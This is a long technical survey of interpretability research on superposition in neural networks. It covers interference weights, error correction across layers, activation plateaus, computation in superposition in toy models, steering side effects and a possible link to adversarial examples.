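The idea of interference weights came partly from the one-layer transformer that Bricken and colleagues studied. An active latent in that model raises the scores of some next tokens and lowers those of others. The researchers calculated these feature-to-token weights by following each latent's direction through the model's remaining matrices to the output. That path runs through a residual stream of only 128 dimensions, so the weights probably contain interference.

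Most of the weights for the latent that responds to Hebrew formed one large group. A smaller, separate group at the high end belonged to Hebrew characters and parts of characters. The weights in the first toy network had a similar distribution, but this is only weak evidence, because many processes could produce many small weights and a few large ones.

A comparison between two transformers with different seeds is more informative. Bricken and colleagues found matching latents for Arabic script in both models, and the latents' activations had a correlation of 0.91. Both latents had high weights to Arabic tokens, but their weights to other tokens were largely unrelated. The researchers suggested that these other weights would ideally all be zero, but that superposition prevents this. The sparse autoencoder might also be partly responsible, since a small error in a latent's direction would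 add random-looking weights.

The latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols, shows why a cutoff fails. Its weights ranged continuously from tokens typical of base64 to ordinary ones. The token "fr", for example, can appear in a base64 string but is also an abbreviation for French, so the latent should raise its score only slightly. A real connection this weak may be no larger than the interference around it.

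### A harmful connection between two tokens

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, a residual stream of 256 dimensions and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They then rewrote it as about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs. The features were estimated with a transcoder, but the direct connections from input tokens to output tokens don't depend on those estimates.

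One of those direct connections starts at the token "IN", which appears in words such as "ACETYLCHOLINE". The largest weight from "IN" raises the score of "utions". In the training data, "utions" never follows "IN", so whenever this weight changes the prediction, the prediction gets worse. The weight is hard to explain as a useful connection that the researchers failed to understand, or as an error in a dictionary.

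The weight did little damage because other parts of the model lowered the score of "utions". Turner and colleagues estimated how much each virtual weight changed the model's output probabilities, which they call its effectiveness. The weight to "utions" was about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". They also measured each weight's helpfulness, which is how much the average loss rises when they remove it.

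Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size. One feature responds mainly to the ends of French and other European words, but its largest weights connected it to Arabic-script tokens and were ineffective or harmful. The largest weights of a feature for Chinese text connected it to suitable tokens and were helpful. So a researcher who looked only at weight size would understand the Chinese feature but might badly misread the French one.

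Effectiveness was a better guide to which weights were helpful. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, but moderately effective weights were a mix of helpful and harmful ones. Removing the least effective 70 percent of weights raised the loss from about 3.4 by only about 0.01, and removing the least effective 85 percent raised it by about 0.07.

That still leaves tens of millions of weights to interpret in a tiny model. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 48 percent had a helpful average effect, although many of these effects were too small to distinguish from zero. Turner and colleagues conclude that filtering out interference will not be enough to make the model readable, and they suspect that doing so also requires better components, such as groups of tokens that play the same role.

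### Working with the weights directly

One could instead try to split a model's weights into separate mechanisms without first choosing features. Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition, for example, looks for components that add up to the trained weights, with only a few needed for any input. It has recovered known mechanisms in toy networks with superposition, but Shi and colleagues point out that nobody has tested whether it separates intended connections from interference when the interference is known.

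Olah and colleagues also doubt that a network's weights are always the sum of the weights for each mechanism. Suppose two features share one dimension as an opposite pair, and the network must double both. A single weight of 2 is enough, because it doubles the shared activation whichever feature is active. Adding a separate weight of 2 for each feature would give 4 instead. The same objection applies to the formula for U above, which adds one term for every ideal connection.

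Another approach is to train models that have few connections to begin with. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes transformers in which training forces the vast majority of weights to zero. People can understand many of the remaining connections, and the neurons in them respond to simple properties such as how deeply a list is nested. For each task, the researchers could replace all but a small group of neurons with their average values and still preserve the model's performance. But Turner and colleagues report that sparser weights make models less capable, and that a replication found some of the resulting circuits did not accurately reflect the model's computation.

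### Can researchers ignore accidental connections?

Olah and colleagues lean towards ignoring interference weights when explaining what training has shaped a model to do. These weights are part of the model but don't help it perform its task, so leaving them out may make the explanation clearer. The researchers are not fully convinced of this and say that it "warrants serious scrutiny". They also mention a hypothesis that interference weights are one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs built to make a model fail. If so, anyone studying such failures would have to keep the weights in the analysis.

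Turner and colleagues' results partly support ignoring them. In their random sample, the helpful weights together lowered the loss about 13 times as much as the harmful ones raised it. The largest harmful effects were also at most a tenth the size of the largest helpful ones.

However, these are averages over ordinary training text. A connection that matters on only one token in a hundred million has almost no effect on the average loss, so the second definition would class it as interference even if it was part of a real mechanism. If that mechanism produced a rare but dangerous behavior, filtering could remove what a safety researcher was looking for. An accidental connection with a low average effect could also have a large effect on an unusual input, where other parts of the model may no longer cancel it.

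### One input or the whole network

Analysing one input at a time avoids most of this problem. On a given input, a connection contributes its virtual weight multiplied by the strength of the feature it starts from, so it contributes nothing if that feature is inactive. Suppose two layers each have a million features, 100 of which are active. There are a trillion virtual weights between the layers, but only 10,000 of them join two active features.

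Researchers can draw these active features and their contributions as an attribution graph, which explains the output for that one input. Olah and colleagues say they developed this method mainly to avoid interference weights. An accidental connection can still appear in the graph if it links two active features, but it belongs in the explanation because it affected the computation.

A description of the whole network has to hold for every input, so it can't leave out a connection because one of its features is inactive on a particular input. Turner and colleagues mention a larger Anthropic model in which many virtual weights joined features that were never active together in millions of tokens. Such a weight might be an accident, or an input that activates both features might not have appeared yet.

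Co-activation is also an unreliable filter because when one feature switches another off, the two are rarely active together. The weight between them then looks unused even though it is suppressing the second feature.

Turner and colleagues found a related case in a feature that is active mainly on line breaks in computer code. Other whitespace tokens, such as spaces, bring in about as much input from earlier tokens as line breaks do, but large negative weights from those whitespace tokens keep the feature from becoming strongly active on them. This feature can therefore be inactive because other parts of the input are suppressing it, whereas the simple picture describes an inactive feature as one whose cue has not appeared.

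## Do trained networks suppress interference?

A threshold can remove most of the interference from a single reading of a layer. But a language model has dozens of layers, and each one computes new features from readouts of earlier ones. Interference that gets past one layer's thresholds becomes part of the next layer's input. For the simple picture's second claim to hold, the readouts of inactive features must stay near zero throughout the model.

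### How small errors grow

A neuron can detect whether features A and B are both present by computing ReLU(A + B − 1). If each readout is exactly 0 or 1, the output is 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise. But if interference can shift each readout by up to 0.01, then when only A is present, the neuron may compute 1.01 + 0.01 − 1 and output 0.02 instead of 0. If the next layer combines two such outputs in the same way, the error can reach 0.04. After six such layers it can reach 0.64, which is closer to 1 (present) than to 0 (absent).

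This is the worst case, since errors with different signs partly cancel. But each layer adds new interference, so a deep network needs some way to remove errors as it goes.

Rounding the readouts would suppress interference. The expression ReLU(2x − 0.5) − ReLU(2x − 1.5) turns any readout x below 0.25 into exactly 0 and any readout above 0.75 into 1. However, it uses two neurons for every feature, and a network that computes in superposition has fewer neurons than features, so it has to use the same neurons to remove interference from many features.

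### Computing with shared neurons

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, designed networks that can do this. Their basic task starts with d features, each either present or absent, and asks for every pair whether both are present. The obvious solution uses one neuron per pair, or about 500 billion neurons for a million features. Their design shares neurons instead:

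1. Connect each neuron to a random selection of features, with weight 1.
2. Give each neuron a bias of −1, so that it outputs zero unless at least two of its features are active.
3. To find out whether A and B are both present, average the outputs of all the neurons that connect to both.

Suppose each feature connects to a random 5 percent of the neurons, and the readout for "A and B" averages the neurons connected to both. If only A and B are active, all of these neurons output 1, so the readout is 1. If only A and C are active, just the 5 percent of these neurons that also connect to C respond, so the readout is 0.05. If only C and D are active, it is about 0.0025. These false readings stay small as long as few features are active together.

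With a fixed number of active features and a fixed tolerance for error, the number of neurons needs to grow only as a power of log d. If the inputs are themselves in superposition, the number needed grows roughly as √d. These results describe very large networks and are less impressive at realistic sizes. Shi and colleagues point out that the power in question, log⁸ d, is about 25 billion for a million features. Leaving unknown constants aside, a tolerance of 0.1 would multiply this by 100, to about 2.5 trillion neurons, which is more than one for each pair of features.

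Hänni and colleagues also prove that a wide enough layer with random weights makes "A and B" linearly readable for every pair of features A and B. A linear probe could therefore find a combined feature that no later layer uses.

### Layers that correct errors

The readouts from this design have small errors, which would grow across many such layers. Hänni and colleagues therefore alternate two kinds of layer. A computing layer computes new features from the current ones, and a correcting layer then re-encodes those new features with interference reduced by a large factor.

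The correcting layer gives each feature a random code of −1s, 0s and 1s, then rounds using ReLUs. When few features are active, most neurons should have one of a few possible values. Rounding to the nearest of these values removes small errors for all the features that share a neuron, without a separate pair of ReLUs for each feature.

This works only if the incoming interference is at most about 1/√m for a layer with m neurons. The layer can handle up to about m^1.5 features. With both kinds of layer, a network can carry out an L-step calculation on d features using 2L layers, and its result is correct on all but a negligible share of inputs. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, each layer needs about d^(2/3)k² neurons, where k is the largest number of features active at any step.

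For a million features, d^(2/3) is 10,000, so the design could in principle use 100 times fewer neurons than features. But with 20 active features, the k² factor is 400, which raises the width to 4 million, or four neurons per feature. The result shows that long calculations in superposition are possible in large, very sparse networks, but not that they would save neurons in a network the size of today's language models.

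The theory also assumes that every feature is fully present or fully absent, that only a few are active at each step, and that the network has no attention layers. Hänni and colleagues acknowledge that many real features may not be sparse. Shi and colleagues note that the argument for deep networks is a proof sketch with draft supporting material. Because the researchers chose the weights themselves, the theorem does not show whether training would find them.

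For later computation, inactive features need readouts that are clearly lower than those of active ones, not just on the correct side of a threshold. Hänni and colleagues prove that two features can each be separable by a threshold while no single layer can make "both present" separable in the same way. This is because inputs with and without a feature may lie arbitrarily close together on either side of the boundary, and a layer with finite weights can't widen the gap enough for all of them.

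### Why computing costs more than storing

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove that computing features takes many more neurons than storing them. They consider networks whose weights can be set to compute any ordered list of d′ outputs, each indicating whether a particular pair of inputs is present. With a fixed number of layers and bits per weight, such a network needs at least on the order of √(d′ log d′) neurons. A layer of n neurons can therefore compute at most about n²/log n features, while it can store exponentially many if few are active at once.

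The proof relies on counting. A million outputs can appear in so many orders that specifying one takes about 18.5 million bits. For a network to produce the outputs in the right order, its weights have to contain that information. With 8 bits per weight, a network with a single square matrix would need at least about 1,500 rows and columns.

Many language models have layers wider than that, so the limit doesn't rule out computing a million features in superposition. The limit also applies to a design that must be able to compute every list in the family. Shi and colleagues note that a network specialized for one list could be smaller.

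Adler and Shavit also designed a network that comes close to the limit. It computes its outputs exactly, so errors don't build up however many copies are chained together. The basic version handles inputs with at most two active features. Allowing k active features multiplies the required size by about k2ᵏ log d, and for k = 20 the factor k2ᵏ alone is about 21 million. One of the network's techniques sends inputs through separate, overlapping channels for each output. Later work found signs of this technique in small networks trained by ordinary methods.

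### Activation plateaus

If a language model corrects errors, small disturbances to its activations should have little effect on later layers. Several research groups have found that later layers hardly respond to a change in an activation vector until the change reaches a certain size. They call the region of little response an activation plateau. Plateaus are more pronounced when more layers separate the change from the measurement, as one would expect if each layer removed some of the error.

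Hänni and colleagues regard the plateaus in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, as only "weak evidence" for error correction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, describe two other explanations. The model may have learned to be robust, so that similar activation vectors lead to the same result. Or activations from real text may lie near a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the whole space, and later layers may return stray vectors to that surface. Neither explanation requires the model to treat feature directions differently from other directions.

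Error correction for superposition must remove small random disturbances while preserving changes along feature directions, because those changes may be real signals. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim set out to test this prediction.

### Testing whether feature directions are special

The researchers tested three sets of candidate feature directions. The first contains 33 contrastive directions, covering 14 concepts such as gender and wealth, 10 natural languages and 9 programming languages. Each contrastive direction is the average difference in activations across at least 30 pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". The second set consists of the 33 most active latents from a Gemma Scope dictionary. The third comes from MELBO, a method that searches for directions with a large effect on later layers and needs no labeled prompts.

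The main experiment used Gemma 2 9B and worked like this:

1. Take a five-token piece of web text and record the residual stream vector for the last token at layer 2.
2. Rotate the vector by a small angle toward a candidate direction, keeping its length the same.
3. Run the rest of the model and measure how far the residual stream at the second-to-last layer has moved.
4. Increase the angle until this movement, taken as the median over 30 texts, passes a threshold.

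Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call the resulting angle the plateau-breaking angle. They measured it for pairs of candidate directions, using each direction alone and a range of mixtures of the two. For each pair, they set the threshold at half the largest response that the less responsive direction could produce alone.

Suppose that the two directions break the plateau at angles α₁ and α₂. A mixture consists of cos φ times one direction plus sin φ times the other, so φ = 45° is an even mixture. If the mixture breaks the plateau at angle α, the researchers look for the exponent p that best fits

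(sin α cos φ / sin α₁)^p + (sin α sin φ / sin α₂)^p = 1

For example, let both directions break the plateau at 20°. For an even mixture, the formula then becomes

sin α = 2^(1/2 − 1/p) × sin 20°

If p = 2, the mixture breaks the plateau at 20°, the same angle as either direction alone. The angle rises to 21.3° if p = 2.42 and 22.6° if p = 3, and it approaches 28.9° as p grows without limit. In that limit, a mixture has no effect until its component along one of the two directions is large enough to break the plateau alone.

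With an exponent of 2, the response depends on a weighted sum of squares. Directions can still differ in their effect, because the formula allows α₁ and α₂ to differ. But such a response can have no more independent preferred directions than the layer has dimensions, so it can't favor all the features of a layer in superposition over their mixtures, whereas a response with a higher exponent can.

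The table gives the average exponents for Gemma 2 9B. The last column shows how much larger sin α must be for an even mixture than for either direction alone, according to the formula, if both directions are equally sensitive.

| Directions | Mean exponent | 95% interval | Extra push for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 | 6.2% |
| SAE latents | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 | 4.3% |
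| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 | 3.3% |
| Differences between random texts | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 | 0.8% |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 | 0.5% |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 | 0.5% |

The last three rows are controls. The differences between random texts are the most demanding control because, like the contrastive directions, they are averages of 30 activation differences, but the paired texts had no concept in common. The gap between 2.42 and 2.05 therefore seems to come from the concepts rather than the averaging.

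The evidence for MELBO is weaker. Its interval barely excludes 2 and overlaps the controls' intervals. MELBO also selects directions for their effect on later layers, which may contribute to their advantage over mixtures.

The contrastive result held in five other models (Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Aya Expanse 8B and Yi 1.5 9B) and when the researchers changed the layers, the measure of response, the threshold or the source of the text. Average exponents ranged from 2.24 to 2.63 across all these variations. When the researchers gradually rotated contrastive directions toward random ones, the exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to about 2.0.

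### A network with known features

A low exponent in a language model could mean that the model favors its features only slightly, or that the candidate directions don't quite match the features. To see how much a mismatch matters, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim repeated the test on a small network whose features they knew. It has 1,024 neurons and 4, 8 or 16 times as many features. Its task is to remove random noise from an input that contains two active features.

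When the researchers pushed the activations along the true directions of inactive features, the exponent was between 3 and 3.4, highest for the network with the most features. It fell toward 2 as they rotated the directions away from the true ones, and at a cosine similarity of about 0.8 it was only 2.3 to 2.6, similar to the values for language models. The true exponents in language models could therefore be considerably higher than 2.4.

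This network is too different from a language model to give a reliable estimate of how much higher. It has only two layers, its features are either on or off, and it uses an unusual activation function. The researchers also gave it random weights and tuned just two numbers, so it shows that the test can detect error correction but doesn't show that training produces it.

### What the test leaves open

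An exponent above 2 doesn't prove that a direction is a feature. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions with high exponents and, in preliminary results, found some that did not otherwise behave like features. They concluded that a high exponent seems to be necessary but not sufficient for a direction to be a feature.

The test also doesn't show directly that language models compute in superposition. The researchers argue that computing in superposition requires this kind of error correction, but the error correction could have other causes. A layer with perpendicular features and a separate threshold for each would also respond more to single features than to mixtures. The 33 contrastive directions could fit without overlap in a space with thousands of dimensions. To show that the model favors more directions than it has dimensions, researchers would have to test far more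 of them.

The plateaus matter more than the exponents for the claim about inactive features. Features such as "this text is in Arabic" were presumably inactive in most of the short web texts. A small push along such a feature's direction had little effect on later layers, so a faint readout did not have the same effect as the fully present feature.

However, the suppression was incomplete. In the researchers' detailed example, pushes toward the wealth and gender directions had a larger typical effect than random pushes at every angle they tested. It is also unclear how these artificial pushes compare with ordinary interference, which may combine many small effects from features that tend to occur together.

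### Can training produce computation in superposition?

Researchers have found it hard to agree on an example of computation in superposition, even in small networks, where it should be easiest to find.

Elhage and colleagues gave an early example of a network that learned to actively suppress interference while computing the absolute values of more features than it had neurons. As Shi and colleagues describe it, some neurons raised the outputs of unrelated features as a side effect, and other neurons compensated by lowering those outputs. The final ReLU then removed any negative result.

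A later example led to a dispute. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse inputs, as a test case for Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition, the weight-splitting method described in the previous section. A network without superposition could compute 50 of the outputs perfectly and ignore the other 50. The trained network had a lower error than this, which suggested that each neuron contributed to more than one output. Braun and colleagues were cautious, however, because they suspected that the solution depended less on sparsity than computation in superposition should.

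Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to unintended mixing between inputs. The network wrote its 100 inputs along random, slightly overlapping directions in a 1,000-dimensional residual stream. The stream carried the inputs straight to the output, so each output also picked up small amounts of the other 99 inputs. The neurons therefore had to cancel this mixing as well as compute the ReLUs.

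Without the mixing, the network did no better than one that computes half the outputs and ignores the rest. A network trained with mixing lost its advantage as soon as the researchers continued training it without mixing. As they increased the amount of mixing, the advantage grew up to a point and then shrank. The network's overall weights closely followed the pattern of the mixing, so it had apparently learned to cancel some interference between its inputs rather than to compute 100 ReLUs with 50 neurons. Bhagat and colleagues could not fully explain the network's solution, and their curves come from single training runs.

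### Changing the loss changes the solution

*Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) removed the mixing and changed how training measures error. With the usual squared error, the network again computed half the outputs and ignored the other half. With the fourth power of the error, it computed all 100 outputs about equally well, and its loss was about 28 times lower than that of a network that ignores half of them.

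Suppose a network can either compute one feature perfectly and make an error of 1 on another, or make an error of 0.8 on both. If the loss squares the errors, the total is 1 for the uneven solution and 1.28 for the even one, so training favors ignoring a feature. If it raises them to the fourth power, the totals are 1 and 0.82, so training favors sharing. The researchers tried five powers above 2, from 2.5 to 8, and all of them led to shared solutions.

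In the shared solution, each feature uses a code of 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron belongs to the codes of 10 to 12 features. A feature has large positive weights to the neurons in its code, about 0.34 on average, and slightly negative weights to the others. Each feature is active on 2 percent of inputs, so two or more of a neuron's features are active together on only about 2 percent of inputs. On the other inputs, the neuron can apply its ReLU to one feature at a time.

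To check that the codes identify the features, the researchers took the activity that one feature produced and moved it to the neurons in another feature's code. In every pair they tested, the network's largest output was then the second feature. They could also rebuild most of the solution from the codes and three numbers, with a loss 13 percent higher than the trained network's. Random codes worked nearly as well if the researchers first rearranged them to reduce the overlap between features. Without that step, random codes gave a loss 1.7 to 1.9 times that of the trained network.

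This network limits interference partly by making all its outputs too small, so an input of 1 produces an output of about 0.81. This reduces the activity that leaks into the many inactive features, but it adds a small error to the active one.

Other small networks have learned similar codes. In Gibson's *Neural networks learn Bloom filters* (2026), a network has to identify which of its inputs are active. It appears to learn something like a Bloom filter, which records a set compactly by letting items share storage positions, though the mechanism is only partly understood. *Computation in superposition: two handcrafted models* studies a network that recognizes valid pairs of first and last names, and finds that training only partly reproduces the designed mechanism. For the task of detecting every pair of features, *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem* reports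 that the trained network differs in important ways from the theoretical design.

Small networks can therefore learn to compute in superposition, but whether they do depends on the task and the loss. Language models are trained on the probability they give to the correct next token, rather than on squared or fourth-power errors, and it is unclear which kind of solution this loss favors.

### Do trained directions keep interference low?

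A network could also limit interference by arranging its feature directions well. In *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) measured the interference that remains when reading each feature along the best possible direction, and compared it with the theoretical minimum.

They first trained 400 small networks under controlled conditions. With fourth-power errors, the average squared interference was almost exactly at the minimum. With squared errors, it was about 19 to 32 times higher, presumably because those networks gave some features almost no direction of their own. This supports the finding that the loss determines whether features share neurons in a usable way. The evidence comes from a different group than the papers in the dispute, which all have Heimersheim as an author.

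Random directions also come close to the minimum, so Borobia and colleagues compared 40 published dictionaries from language models with them. Of these dictionaries, 24 came from SAEs and 16 were made of the directions in which a model's own neurons write. All 40 had more interference than random directions, by about 0.5 to 20 percent. In every dictionary, it also took 4 to 40 fewer active features than with random directions to make some feature impossible to read reliably with an inner product and a threshold.

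SAEs trained on a model with random weights came much closer to the minimum, so the extra interference seems to reflect what the language model has learned. It may include useful overlap between related features, as well as distortions such as absorption. The failures are also worst cases, which ordinary text may rarely produce. Still, nothing in the measurements suggests that training spreads feature directions out better than chance. If language models do keep interference from activating inactive features, they probably rely more on thresholds and later correction than on feature directions.

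## Can a feature be set off by something other than its own input?

In the simple picture, a feature stays dormant until a matching input arrives. Some researchers test this by steering a network along one feature's direction and looking for signs of another. Others build inputs that lack a property and check whether the network responds as though the property were there.

The readout equation predicts that both should be possible. If a researcher adds an amount δ of feature j's direction to the activation vector, the readout of feature i changes by

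δ (wᵢ · wⱼ)

The strength of feature i does not appear in this expression, so the change is the same whether feature i is active or inactive. Suppose the two directions overlap by 0.1, and later layers treat a readout above 0.5 as a sign that feature i is present. When feature i is inactive, feature j at its normal strength of 1 moves the readout by 0.1, too little to cross the threshold. If a researcher steers along feature j's direction with a strength of 10, the readout moves by 1, as much as if feature i were fully active.

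A push this strong affects many features at once. In the earlier example of a million random directions in 4,096 dimensions, about 690 features overlap any given feature by more than 0.05. Steering at strength 10 would push all of them past the threshold. None would cross it at strength 1, because the largest overlap is only about 0.08.

### Steering towards an unrelated concept

In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) tested this in two small language models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2 small. They took published SAEs with 32,768 latents each and looked for pairs of latents with overlapping directions but unrelated meanings. To compare meanings, they used a second model to convert GPT-4o-mini's short descriptions of the latents into vectors. They treated two latents as unrelated if their descriptions' vectors were dissimilar enough.

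They then chose 180 target latents in Pythia-70M and 480 in GPT-2 small. For each target, they steered the model along unrelated latents whose overlap with the target ranged from almost zero to more than 0.4. As the model completed sentences in which a word typical of the target would fit, they measured how far its predictions moved towards the tokens that activate the target most strongly.

In both models, steering along an unrelated latent moved the predictions towards the target, and the effect grew with the overlap. The baseline was steering along random latents. The trend remained when the researchers used stricter cutoffs for "unrelated" and when they controlled for the similarity of the two descriptions. In one example from Pythia-70M, the target responded to geographical locations, and the researchers steered along a latent for particular surnames. This raised the probability of "Berlin"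 after "In the next week, we will go to" by 2.5 percentage points and that of "London" by 1.2.

On the main measure, the effect was about a hundred times smaller in GPT-2 small than in Pythia-70M. This was partly because some targets in GPT-2 small barely affected the predictions even when the researchers steered along the target itself. Leaving out such targets in both models reduced the difference to about tenfold. The effect in Gemma 2 2B, which has more layers than either model, was between the other two, so depth alone does not explain the difference.

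A second measure was the total probability of the target's top tokens. At high overlap, it rose by a similar factor in all three models, roughly a hundredfold. But this increase is relative, and a token with almost no probability can become a hundred times more likely and still be very unlikely.

These results are closer to an upper limit than to a typical effect. For each sentence, Gong and colleagues tried a range of positive and negative steering strengths and kept the one that favored the target most. High overlaps are also uncommon. In one layer of Pythia-70M, about 85 percent of pairs overlapped by less than 0.1.

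### Are the two latents really unrelated?

The machine-written descriptions can miss what two latents have in common. One overlapping pair consisted of a latent for playing cards and one for people who write economic studies. Both respond to the word "Card", which is also an economist's surname.

To see how common such links are, Gong and colleagues used two language models to examine about 459,000 pairs that had high overlap but dissimilar descriptions. At least one model found a plausible link in 28 percent of the pairs. The models' labels often differed, with one marking 27 percent of the pairs as related and the other fewer than 10 percent.

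In another test, GPT-5-mini compared high-overlap pairs of features with low-overlap pairs whose descriptions were about equally dissimilar, and rated the high-overlap pair as more closely related 64 percent of the time. Some of the steering effect may therefore come from features with related meanings, which tend to have aligned directions, rather than from interference between unrelated features.

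One of the published examples from GPT-2 small is hard to count as a success. The researchers targeted a latent for expressions of sadness by steering along a latent for positive or negative outcomes of events. After a sentence about a woman hearing bad news, steering made the words "grateful", "blessed" and "excited" more likely. These words express emotions other than sadness, and the descriptions of the two latents seem related.

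The results also depend on the SAEs. A latent's direction can contain part of another feature, as when the latent for "short" absorbed "starts with S". Steering along that direction adds the other feature directly, so the effect could occur without interference and would still be larger when the overlap is larger. Ruling this out would require identifying the two features without an SAE.

Gong and colleagues also steered along directions calculated from the model's gradients, which measure how its activations respond to small changes in the input. These directions had about ten times the effect of the SAE directions, but the effect hardly depended on how much the latents overlapped, and the target's own gradient direction worked less well than those of the unrelated latents. If overlap between the latents caused the effect, the effect should depend strongly on overlap, and the target's own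 direction should work better than the unrelated ones. The researchers suggest that gradients need not follow the overlaps that an SAE finds, and that SAE latents are somewhat arbitrary. They may be right, but then only the experiments with SAE directions support interference as the cause.

The researchers also report that some interference patterns shared by the two small models carry over to larger models, but not for every kind of concept.

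### From steering to ordinary text

Steering changes a network's activations directly, so it does not quite test whether only a matching *input* can set a feature off. It shows that one feature can affect another's readout, but ordinary text might never change the activations enough for this to happen.

Effects from text may be weaker because text activates features at normal strengths, where most overlaps are too small to move a readout past a threshold, and because later layers resist small disturbances. But a text also activates many features at once, and related features may push a readout in the same direction.

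Gong and colleagues also activated the overlapping latents through text, and the results were much less consistent. In Pythia-70M, words associated with high-overlap latents brought place names into the model's 30 most likely next tokens in 37 percent of trials, compared with 35 percent for random words. For scientific terms, the rates were 23 percent for high-overlap words and 29 percent for random words. In GPT-2 small, high-overlap words did slightly better than random words for scientific terms and worse for numbers. A text full of surnames may therefore have little effect on a model's features for places, even though a strong push along a surname direction does affect them.

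### Reducing the side effects of steering

Researchers who steer a model usually want to change only one thing. In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) derived an upper limit on the side effects. In their simplified model, the network reads each feature along its own direction, and the readouts determine the probabilities of the possible outputs. They compared these probabilities with those of an ideal network with no interference between features.

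Suppose that K randomly chosen features are active, with independent strengths that average zero and have variance σ², and that a researcher pushes one feature by δ. Averaged over the choice of feature, the squared difference between the two sets of probabilities is at most

C (d − 1) μ (Kσ² + δ²)

Here d is the number of features, μ is the average squared overlap between their directions, and C depends on how strongly the readouts affect the output. The term Kσ² comes from interference that was already present, and δ² comes from the push. With 20 active features of variance 1, a push of 10 raises Kσ² + δ² from 20 to 120.

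The limit is proportional to μ, so less overlap in the dictionary lowers the limit on side effects. But the actual side effects may be far below the limit. The simplified model leaves out the thresholds and later layers that could filter out interference in a real network, and the limit was loose even in the researchers' own small numerical example.

Miller and colleagues then tried to reduce the overlap in Gemma 2 2B. They started from an SAE with 65,536 latents for the middle of the model and trained it further with a penalty on overlap between its directions. Next, they fixed those directions, inserted the SAE into the model so that all information had to pass through it, and retrained the model on mathematical word problems to work with the SAE in place.

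Such a penalty can remove only the extra overlap that SAE training has produced, because random directions already have nearly the smallest average overlap possible.

To test the result, the researchers found 12 latents for male first names and chose 30 word problems about a man or boy. For every combination, they switched off the latent for the name in the problem and switched on the latent for another name, which gave 3,960 tests. An ideal intervention would change the name and leave the reasoning intact.

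With the strictest penalty, the new name appeared in the solution in 74.9 percent of tests, compared with 62.2 percent without a penalty. The old name almost always disappeared, and the share of correct answers was about the same. In a separate example, replacing the latent for "Mike" with one for aquariums led the model to write about "Aquaman", and it still solved the problem.

A missing name is only indirect evidence of interference, so the researchers also measured how much of the original solution's wording the model preserved and how much the set of active latents changed. A cleaner intervention should preserve more of the wording and change that set less.

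| Weight of the overlap penalty | Wording preserved | Change in active latents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.763 | 0.222 |
| 0.000001 | 0.746 | 0.254 |
| 0.00001 | 0.730 | 0.235 |
| 0.0001 | 0.773 | 0.214 |

The strictest penalty was slightly better than none on both measures, but the two milder penalties were worse. Tests that swapped animals and locations also gave mixed results. The strictest penalty preserved more of the wording for animals but not for locations, and it clearly reduced the change in active latents only for locations.

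The model with the strictest penalty also used about a third fewer latents than the one without a penalty. Its cleaner interventions may therefore come partly from representing fewer features, rather than the same number with less overlap. In a smaller replication with Llama 3.2 1B, stricter penalties again made the new name appear more often, and the two strictest also removed the old name more reliably.

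Miller and colleagues retrained each model around a modified dictionary, so their results show that training can reduce the side effects of steering, but not that those effects were small in the original model.

### How many small changes can add up

Adversarial examples are inputs built to make a network fail, often photographs with changes too faint for a person to notice. Elhage and colleagues suggested that superposition could make networks vulnerable to such changes.

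The effects of small overlaps with random signs mostly cancel, but an altered input can make them add up. Suppose that 1,000 features each overlap an inactive feature by 0.015, with mixed signs. If the input changes the strength of each by 0.05, and every change matches the sign of its overlap, each contributes less than 0.001, but together they raise the inactive feature's readout by 0.75, past a threshold of 0.5.

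In this model, superposition lets an attacker move a readout further with a set of changes of the same total size, measured as the square root of the sum of their squares. When features are perpendicular, a readout moves only if its own feature changes, so a change of size 1 moves it by at most 1. When d features are spread as evenly as possible over m dimensions, a change of size 1 can move a readout by √(d/m), which is about 16 for a million features in 4,096 dimensions.

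This calculation assumes that someone can raise or lower every feature independently, which no real picture or text allows. But real networks have many layers, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) points out that false activations in one layer become inputs to the next, where they can add up again.

### Tests in toy networks

In the original toy networks, vulnerability to adversarial examples more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension. But Elhage and colleagues were "hesitant to speculate" about how much superposition contributes to this vulnerability in practice, because other theories explain adversarial examples without superposition.

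Gorton and Lewis repeated the experiment with a stronger attack on networks that stored up to 100 features in 20 dimensions. Vulnerability again rose with superposition, except for a dip when the features formed opposite pairs. They did not explain the dip, but it may occur because a ReLU removes the interference within an opposite pair when only one of the two features is active.

In these experiments, the researchers controlled superposition by changing how sparse the features were. This also changed the inputs on which they measured vulnerability, so the effect of superposition is hard to separate from the effect of the inputs. Stevinson and colleagues avoided this problem by using a network that receives evidence for several classes, compresses it into a few dimensions and must identify the class with the most evidence. They could read each class's direction from the weights, without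 an SAE. They could also recompute the correct answer after altering an input, so they knew for certain when the network was wrong.

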